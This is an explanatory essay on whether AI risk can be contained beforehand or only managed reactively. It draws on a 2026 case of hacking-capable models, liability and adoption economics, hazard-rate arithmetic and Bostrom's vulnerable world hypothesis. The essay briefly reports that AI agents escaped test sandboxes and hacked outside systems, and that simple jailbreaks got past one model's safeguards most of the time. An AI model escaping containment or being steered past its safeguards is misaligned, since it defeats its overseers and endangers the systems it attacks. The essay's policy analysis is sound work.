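# Can AI Risk Be Contained in Advance, or Only Managed as Harms Arise?

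## What it means to contain AI risk or to manage it reactively

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways nobody intended. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when to deal with that harm. Some want containment, which means setting technical, legal and social limits before harm occurs to keep a technology under control. Others expect reactive management, which means dealing with harms after they appear, through repair, new rules, liability and enforcement. The dispute is partly about whether to impose limits, since they cost money and block useful applications, and partly about whether limits can hold. If they cannot, society will end up reacting to harms whether or not anybody chose to.

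### One capability, withheld and then released

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, and the jump in its abilities led Anthropic to decide against general release. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic instead gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could find the flaws first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that they found more than 10,000. Somebody still has to write a patch for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install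 it. Anthropic planned to move its support towards that slower work. Some of that work sped up, and Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

The Chinese company Z.ai handled a similar capability differently. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed the public release by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the model's parameters under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This made GLM-5.3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.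 Anthropic sells a competing product, so the comparison deserves some caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 ahead of other open-weight models on raw hacking ability.

Defenders then seem largely to have answered attacks one by one. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning of a coming surge in attacks, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly found flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were pairing ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.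 The NCSC did not name GLM-5.3, so the model's part in the rise is plausible but unproven, and the resold access shows that attackers can get hold of closed models too.

Removing the attackers' tools from public view also had little effect. ARTEX, the framework that worried the NCSC most, disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub, but researchers later identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX control consoles, of which 7,596, or about nine in ten, first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so one operator may appear more than once, but the increase is still clear.

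The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In this case it ran from April to about the end of August, a little under five months. (Anthropic had released a public model of the same class in June, but with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).) The exposure window is the time during which a dangerous capability is widely available but the defence against it is not yet in place. A company that installed its repairs in July had no exposure window for those flaws, while one that never installs them has a window with no end. A reactive period is a time when such windows keep opening, in hacking or elsewhere, so that new AI harms keep arriving before defences against them are in place.

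### Three things people call containment

"Contain" has at least three meanings in this debate, so a claim that containment has failed can be true in one sense and false in another. The statement that Anthropic contained its model and Z.ai did not, though natural, is ambiguous for this reason.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" in the broadest sense, to mean limits on a whole technology. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* points out that the word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and that people now hear it mostly in connection with nuclear power. Suleyman does not regard technology as a Soviet-style adversary, but he thinks keeping control of AI will take the same sort of long-range plan.

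AI developers and security researchers often use "containment" in a much narrower sense, to mean sandboxing, which is running an AI system in a closed computing environment so that it cannot act outside it. Sandboxing matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which agents got out of their test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews republished. In news about those cases, "escaped containment" means that a sandbox failed.

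Finally, access restriction limits who can build, obtain or use a capable model. Companies restrict access through selective release, and governments through measures such as export controls. Policy writers call this nonproliferation when it is a state's main strategy. Project Glasswing and Z.ai's two-week delay were both examples of access restriction.

Sandboxing and access restriction can both form part of containment in Suleyman's sense, but either can fail without the other failing. An agent can break out of a test environment while its parameters remain on the developer's servers. Even the most careful sandbox at Z.ai would not control a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own hardware. It is therefore clearer to use "containment" only for the broad sense and to call the two narrower measures "sandboxing" and "access restriction".

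### Suleyman's containment problem

Suleyman set out the broad sense of containment in *The Coming Wave* (2023), his book with Michael Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that constrain a technology at every level. Suleyman put it more plainly in a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative* (2023), saying that people should always be able to slow or stop a technology at any stage of its development or use.

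The first of these describes means and the second describes a result, and a country could have all of the means without getting the result. A country that licenses developers, audits their models and punishes misuse still cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Under the interview's test, GLM-5.3 is uncontained, whatever rules apply to its users.

Suleyman compares containment to guardrails that are strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe but not so invasive that they create a dystopia. He does not mean a sealed box, except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens. His example of success is the modern aircraft, which he credits to a very strict licensing regime.

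He calls containment seemingly impossible partly because useful technologies have historically become cheaper and easier to use, then spread to nearly everyone. He told Marketplace that only about 20 organisations could train very powerful models in 2023, and that 200 million people might be able to within a decade, which was a guess about falling computing costs. The other reason is that companies want the profits, and every government wants to be at the technological frontier even while it fears what the technology will do. A state that holds back alone gives up an advantage to its rivals. Regulation does not remove that pressure, and he thinks regulators can only write rules for what they anticipate.

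Suleyman thinks some technologies are harder to contain than others, and he offers nine questions for telling them apart. These include whether a technology has one purpose or many, whether it is physical or software, how fast its price is falling, whether safer substitutes exist, and whether it favours attackers or defenders. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. A model with strong hacking skills is hard to contain by most of these criteria, because it is general-purpose software and the same skills serve attack and defence. Another question concerns resource constraints, which Suleyman thinks help containment in the near term because advanced chips require rare machinery and expertise. Open weights weaken this constraint, since anyone who downloads a model needs enough hardware to run it but not to train it.

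He argues that containment is necessary because AI and synthetic biology could let a small group damage systems on which millions of people depend, and because AI may come to operate without oversight. He writes that without containment, every discussion of a technology's benefits or ethical faults is inconsequential. The book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and its second-to-last chapter is "Containment Must Be Possible". He agreed at once when Marketplace's interviewer asked whether he was really arguing both.

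The two titles don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about how people and states behave and the "must" in the second expresses a need. But the need for containment is not evidence that it can be achieved, so the practical case depends entirely on the ten steps in the final chapter, which reviewers have criticized. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs accept much of the warning but find many of the remedies naive. They respond to Suleyman's call for an Apollo programme on AI safety with the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem with a clear finish, whereas international AI safety has no agreed solution and no single body in charge. They also ask whether any conceivable institution could detect and prevent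 dangerous AI development worldwide. Suleyman partly concedes the point when he writes that the "we" who should act does not yet exist and that people will have to build it.

In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, US Air Force captain Brad Worley argues that Suleyman overstates the threat and that most of the steps he proposes are impractical because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would require. Worley also objects that the book jumps to worst cases, such as total surveillance, and overlooks the possibility that societies will adjust to these technologies gradually. He does not say how such adjustment would work.

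### Adaptation: acting on the harm and not on the capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of intervention by where they act in a causal chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to various people, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and further damage (the "impact") follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion. For example, a developer might decline to build a system, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or release it in stages. Adaptation acts on the remaining steps, reducing the expected damage from a capability without changing the capability or who has it.

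The running example is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

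Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can hide its employees' names and contact details so that the criminal has nobody to write to, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter the attempt. Defence tries to stop the messages from succeeding once they are sent. The manufacturer can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy tries to limit the harm once the criminal has got in. The manufacturer might keep false documents among the real ones so that the buyer cannot trust what was stolen. The government can also make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign state, because blueprints are often of little use without people who know how to read them.

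One can write this as a product, although Bernardi and colleagues do not:

expected damage = P(harmful use) × P(initial harm, given that use) × expected impact, given that harm

Avoidance lowers the first term, defence the second and remedy the third. If each measure halves its own term and leaves the others unchanged, an eighth of the expected damage remains. Modest measures can therefore greatly reduce the damage when layered, even if none is fully effective. Where the impact is irreversible, however, remedy can do very little, so reducing the damage depends on avoidance and defence.

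Bernardi and colleagues argue that society needs to adapt to AI because keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation gets harder every year. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore covers smaller and smaller actors over time, perhaps eventually private individuals. They acknowledge that a rule aimed only at the leading models of the time may stay workable for longer. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A model without knowledge of virology would be less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

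Adaptation can be proactive as well as reactive, because people can put a measure in place before the point in the causal chain where it acts. The false documents, for example, take effect only after a break-in, but the company has to plant them beforehand.

| | Changes which capabilities exist or spread | Reduces the harm they do |
|---|---|---|
| **In place before harm** | Giving a hacking-capable model only to selected defenders | Repairing software, training staff, planting false documents |
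| **Begun after harm** | Cutting off customers who broke the terms of use | Restoring damaged systems, compensating victims |

Besides containing AI risk in advance or reacting to harms as they arise, people can prepare for harms that nobody manages to prevent. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Project Glasswing combined containment with preparation. Restricting access gained a few months, which partners used to make repairs. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives people time to prepare.

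Their framework does not show that preparation will be enough. They make no claims about how well any particular measure works, and they note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. The more common, wider meaning is a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Both kinds of resilience require institutions and money before the harm arrives.

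### The main positions

Stopping or slowing AI development is the earliest form of intervention. The strongest version would halt the training of more capable models. Mitcham and Fuchs report that Suleyman takes a more limited position, arguing that development can be slowed for a time and in some areas, and that the time gained is worth having. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed a plan for pacing development. Any such proposal depends on rivals slowing down as well.

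A second camp lets development continue but restricts access to the resulting models. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building cyberattacks. This works only while nobody else releases an equivalent model, so it seems to delay wider access rather than prevent it permanently. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tells defenders to act before today's most advanced hacking capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

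Advocates of resilience assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and want society to be ready for them. Bernardi and colleagues share this view, though they present adaptation as a complement to restriction, not a replacement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and make resilience the centre of AI policy. Resilience depends on defenders acting on the warning they get. The NCSC's findings give reason to doubt that they will, because the weaknesses under attack in late 2026 were not new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

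People more often predict that harms will be dealt with as they arise than defend this as a principle. Security professionals quoted in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) expected to be finding and patching holes "forever". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes closest to defending the approach. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stands by this view. But Lambert was writing at the end of October, after a month of critical software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", and he admitted that he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. His main reason for calm is that a flaw is only one step in an attack.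 The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to the page. Lambert expects an expensive change in how the industry handles software, and he trusts people to muddle through it.

Muddling through requires that society survive its mistakes and still be able to learn from them. The key quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. "Catastrophe" means harm on a very large scale, though researchers set the threshold in different places. Over an illustrative reactive period of thirty years, a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 3% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a rate of 1% a year gives about a 26% chance.

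## When learning from harm works and when it fails: the theory

Societies deal with most faulty products reactively. A toaster catches fire, its owner complains, investigators find a bad part, and the manufacturer recalls the model before many more kitchens burn. This works only if the society responding to the harm can survive it, somebody notices it, investigators can trace it to its cause, and somebody can correct that cause before the harm recurs at a larger scale.

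Anyone who expects to manage AI reactively assumes that all four hold, at least for the harms that matter most. There are good reasons to want them to hold. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, argues that harms that emerge only in real-world use cannot be reliably predicted, even with very sophisticated advance checks. If so, some harms will occur whatever regulators do beforehand, and the law will need a way to decide who pays for them. It is still an open question which harms a society can safely leave to be dealt with after they occur.

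### The four assumptions applied to AI

Most AI harms so far have been survivable, in the sense that society could still respond to them. A company that loses its files to an AI-assisted attack may go bankrupt, but the police, the courts and the software industry remain. A survivable harm can still be permanent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers in a way that people survived but could not reverse.

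Whether people notice a harm depends on its kind. Ransomware victims know at once, because the attackers demand money. A job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn of the bias, and the employer may not either, because it shows only when somebody compares thousands of decisions.

Tracing harms to their causes is harder still. While nobody knows how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, it is difficult to tell which developer should have acted differently, or whether withholding one model would have helped.

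Correction depends mostly on who holds the technology. A developer can change or switch off a model that it runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, correction depends on whether defenders repair their systems before attackers reach the next victim.

All four assumptions must hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding for some type of harm, the chance that all four held would be about 66%.

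### Collingridge's dilemma

The fourth assumption has the longest history of criticism. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily control a technology only while it is young, when they don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

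A technology becomes harder to change because people build other things around it. Firms reorganise their work, customers form habits, and industries acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He thought competition made entrenchment worse, because rivals race to improve the dominant design and stop looking at alternatives. He also blamed experts who work for the organisations that promote a technology, because they tend to be too optimistic about it.

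Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, since he did not expect forecasts to become good enough. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. He also wanted decisions whose mistakes people could discover and fix quickly, with little loss compared with having chosen correctly. On this view, long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure count against a technology. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions, but did not say how to identify them in advance or how they would gain influence over powerful firms.

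AI does not fit neatly into his categories. A developer can update a hosted model much faster than an engineer can rebuild a power station, so some errors are easy to correct. But frontier models need expensive data centres. And a business that has replaced its staff and procedures with an AI system may be unable to go back, even if the developer can change the system overnight.

Many societies have controlled technological risks, so the dilemma is not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why by treating knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. When a new machine does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, regulators understand the danger before they have any experience of the machine. In other cases, knowledge is poor but control is strong, because a few competent organisations run all the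 dangerous facilities and can build in several layers of protection.

By this reasoning, AI-written phishing messages are a fairly tractable problem, since companies already know how fraud works. Other AI risks look worse on both counts. The article lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, whose harms depend so much on how people use them that a rule can easily cover the wrong activities. Even in the article's success stories, regulators often caught up with pollution only after industry had spread it widely, which the article counts as success only if nature can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing in the meantime.

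### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought trying to prevent every harm was itself dangerous. He developed the argument at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988), but an early version appears in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the letter, he defined resilience more narrowly than most people do, as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. He contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to find and remove dangers beforehand.

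He argues first that people discover what is wrong with a technology largely by using it, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also stops them from learning. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody put up with the first. He also argues that anticipation takes many resources, because possible harms far outnumber those that actually occur. Resources that a society uses to guard against imaginary dangers are then unavailable when a real and unexpected one appears.

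The later book adds Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice," which holds that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, one firm tries a new process and goes bankrupt, and the others learn from it. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, points out that backups and competing suppliers protect the whole only if they fail independently of one another. Many AI products run on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them at once and leave no unaffected part to take over.

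According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he expected preventive measures to do more harm than good. He also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, according to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*. In his letter he called for defences against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry.

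In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, written a decade before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This is hard to reconcile with the book's preference for resilience whenever prediction is poor, because unrecoverable harms may also be unpredictable. People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about harms that are both unrecoverable and badly understood. For these harms, Wildavsky's general rule of waiting and responding conflicts with his exception for harms that people can't recover from.

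Short also argues that many hazards that seem new are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often because governments paid for monitoring before anybody knew what it would find. So the ability to notice harm depends partly on the anticipation that Wildavsky distrusted. Short further objects that adding up society's gains and losses leaves out who gains and who loses. People who suffer from other people's experiments may not be consoled that the average person has become safer.

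### Shavell on liability and safety rules

Liability is the main legal tool of reactive management. It can prevent harm as well as pay for it, because a firm that expects to pay will take care beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out when this incentive is strong enough. His standard model, which Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, summarises, has a firm that spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society wants the lowest total of

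x + p(x) × h

A firm that must always pay for the harm it causes faces the same total cost as society, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. The court only has to observe the harm and make the firm pay, without knowing anything about the technology.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when private parties know more about their own risks than the authorities do. Regulation has the advantage when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or would probably escape a lawsuit. The fourth consideration is administrative cost.

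Inability to pay weakens a firm's incentive to take care because the firm cannot lose more than it has. If a company with $2 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, it compares the cost of care with a possible loss of $2 billion, and so takes far too little care. The incentive also weakens when firms can escape suit. If victims can prove only a quarter of the cases, the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. A court can correct for this by multiplying damages by four, but the company in the example would then owe $400 billion, which it is even less able to pay. Liability is therefore especially weak at deterring harms that are both very large and hard to trace.

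AI developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. The size of the possible harms and the difficulty of tracing them favour rules. Administrative costs favour liability if accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive, and by the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

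*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction within AI. It finds that liability is reasonably well suited to harms from products such as household robots and self-driving cars, but is a weak way to govern the development of frontier models. With frontier models, the usual worry is that a customer will misuse the model and injure a third party. Under a negligence rule, judges and juries would have to decide afterwards how much care the developer should have taken to prevent the customer's crime.

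A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that either liability or regulation can be the better tool, and that using both is generally best. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack knowledge, and under liability alone, firms that might escape paying take too little care.

### An economic model in which waiting pays

Economists have since tried to calculate how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster. After the disaster, it does damage in every sector that uses it, and the damage is greater if the technology is more advanced. Only some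 sectors can then switch back to the old technology.

Society does not know whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability it assigns to one, and let λ be the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one. As long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 a year, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By this equation, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

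A sector should switch when the gain from doing so now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck later. Write O and N for what the sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, g and G for their growth rates, and d for the yearly damage as a multiple of N. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η. Finally, ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future output than present output. In the simplest case, where all sectors are equally suited to the new technology, the rule is

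N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector is trapped. The bracket is the present value of the trapped sector's losses, which would be the old output it gives up and the damage it suffers beyond what the new technology produces.

With damage between one and five times output, and half of the sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. Even the least dangerous sector should then wait about 18 years to adopt it. If the technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because the technology's damage grows along with its benefits. Future losses also weigh more heavily when growth is close to the discount rate, while a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When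 damages are small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies wider adoption.

Private firms would adopt the new technology too quickly, because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. They call the second policy a regulatory sandbox, which is unrelated to sandboxing an AI agent.

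The exact number of years deserves little weight, since the paper describes the quantities involved as hugely uncertain. The model's assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology matters more. It means that society can find out that a technology is dangerous just by waiting, without anyone adopting it.

### Gans's reply: some harms appear only in use

Joshua Gans, an economist, built a model in which the information is not free. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, has two periods and a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each, from x = 0 (not at all) to x = 1 (everywhere). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the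 first period equals x, the extent of adoption. After a first period without bad news, the probability becomes

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

This stays at μ if nobody adopts AI, because the planner has learned nothing, and drops to zero if everybody does, because the harm would have appeared.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption brings b − μd in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which is worth (1 − μ)b, multiplied by a discount factor δ because it comes later. The total is positive when

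μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in this denominator, but its payoff gives a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and the discount factor is 0.9, a planner who could not learn would adopt AI only when the probability of harm was below 25%. A planner who can learn by using AI should try it everywhere at any probability up to about 39%, accepting an expected loss at first in return for the information.

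The result changes when adoption cannot be reversed. With the same numbers, the planner should start with full adoption only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 20%, the best first step is to adopt AI in roughly 69% of uses. At 28%, it is to try AI in about 42% of uses, whereas a planner who could not learn would not adopt it. Being able to learn from use makes an optimistic planner adopt less at first and a pessimistic planner adopt more, so Gans's conclusions aren't a general case for speed. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends running more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

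The model's results depend on the four assumptions. If regulators noticed a harm only half the time even under full adoption, the cutoff in the reversible example would fall from 39% to about 30%. The model also assumes that the planner always reaches the second period and can act on what the first one revealed, so it does not apply to a harm that leaves nobody to use the information.

The two papers differ more on facts than on economics. Waiting for a laboratory test makes sense if the test can reveal the danger, but such tests may miss dangers that come from how millions of people respond to a system, as with a new social media algorithm. Laboratory tests seem more likely to reveal a model's ability to help build a weapon than its effect on schooling.

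In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning, so information arrives both as a technology expands and as time passes. A firm can expand the technology but never shrink it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares more about the possible gains, or less about the possible harms, than society does. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, using only what it knows. It makes that path a ceiling for the firm and revises it as news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows privately.

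The idea behind the proof is that if a firm keener than society still chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society gains from its caution. If the firm wants to go faster, the limit stops it. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a related answer, combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. Both policies need a regulator that can see how far a technology has spread and can enforce the limit. A speed limit can govern the release of an open-weight model but not the copies afterwards.

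### How small yearly risks add up

The economic models treat disaster as something that happens once and has a cost. For a catastrophe that would end a society's ability to learn, the more useful quantity is the chance of avoiding it year after year. If h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

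Each bracket is the chance of surviving one year, given survival up to that year. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of surviving all the years.

| Hazard rate | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 3% | 10% |
| 1% every year | 26% | 63% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 9% | 10% |

In the third row, where the rate falls by a tenth each year, the total risk of catastrophe never exceeds about 10%, however long people wait. Any constant rate eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. A rate that starts at only 0.1% but rises by a tenth each year gives a total risk of about 15% over 30 years, which is higher than if the rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year.

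A long period of reacting to harms as they arise is therefore tolerable only if the hazard rate is very low or falls. To keep the total risk below 1% over 30 years, a constant rate would have to be below about one in 3,000 a year. Experts' estimates of the actual risk differ enormously.

Waiting to see what happens does not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose someone thinks the annual rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 48%, and thirty years to about 43%, because a quiet decade is likely at either rate. People can learn more from near misses and smaller accidents, provided these have the same causes as the catastrophe.

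### Will the hazard rate fall?

Many writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, expect the risk to fall. They call the present a "time of perils" that will end once people are wise or well protected enough. One argument for this view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, risk rises with consumption until society moves enough of its research into protection, then falls. Pollution has sometimes risen and then fallen in this way as countries became richer.

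The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which he thinks depends on the danger being temporary. If risk stays high, humanity could survive this century and still die out soon after, so reducing the risk now would gain much less. He finds little evidence that the risk will undergo a large and lasting fall.

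He objects to the economic argument because it treats danger as a by-product of consumption. That may be true of climate change, but people who fear engineered viruses or AI think the danger comes from new technology itself, and a richer society may keep inventing more such technology. He is also not persuaded by the argument from growing wisdom, because its defenders would have to show that wisdom will grow quickly and cut risk by a very large factor. Settling other planets could protect people from an asteroid, but it would take a long time and might not help at all against a hostile AI system.

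Given Thorstad's objections, anyone who accepts a 1% yearly risk today because they expect it to decline soon needs to say what will make it decline and when. If the rate stays at 1% for 20 years and only then begins to fall by a tenth a year, the 30-year total is about 23%, compared with 9% if it starts falling now. The objections do not show that the rate will stay constant, and Thorstad himself is sceptical of high estimates of existential risk.

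### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to jump. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one more through luck than through care. They have no way to put a ball back once they have drawn it.

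His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to produce. Nobody could have known this before doing the physics. If people could build a bomb at home from ordinary materials, a very small share of the population could destroy many cities, and punishing them afterwards would be pointless.

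The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few will want to cause destruction. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

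The obvious remedies are drastic. To stop every individual from using a weapon that is easy to make, a government might have to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software and human officers check for forbidden activity. Countries would also need strong global governance, since a single state that refused to take part could let the weapon spread. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he recognises that a tyranny could use it.

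The risk of permanent dictatorship should be counted together with the danger that surveillance is meant to reduce. Suppose surveillance cuts the yearly risk of devastation from 1% to 0.2% but adds a 0.9% yearly risk of permanent dictatorship. The total yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.1%. Defenders of surveillance can answer that dictatorships have usually ended, while extinction is permanent, but the surveillance might be what makes a dictatorship last.

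Another reply is that the urn leaves out the order and combination of discoveries. A vaccine platform may make a later virus survivable, so whether a ball is black depends partly on what people drew before it. This favours developing defences first, which is a form of adaptation, though doing so helps less against a weapon that acts faster than any defence. The hypothesis also does not establish that AI is a black ball. If dangerous AI work needs large and visible facilities, governments may be able to control it by watching those facilities rather than the whole population. This becomes harder as the work gets cheaper.

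### The argument that there is no second try

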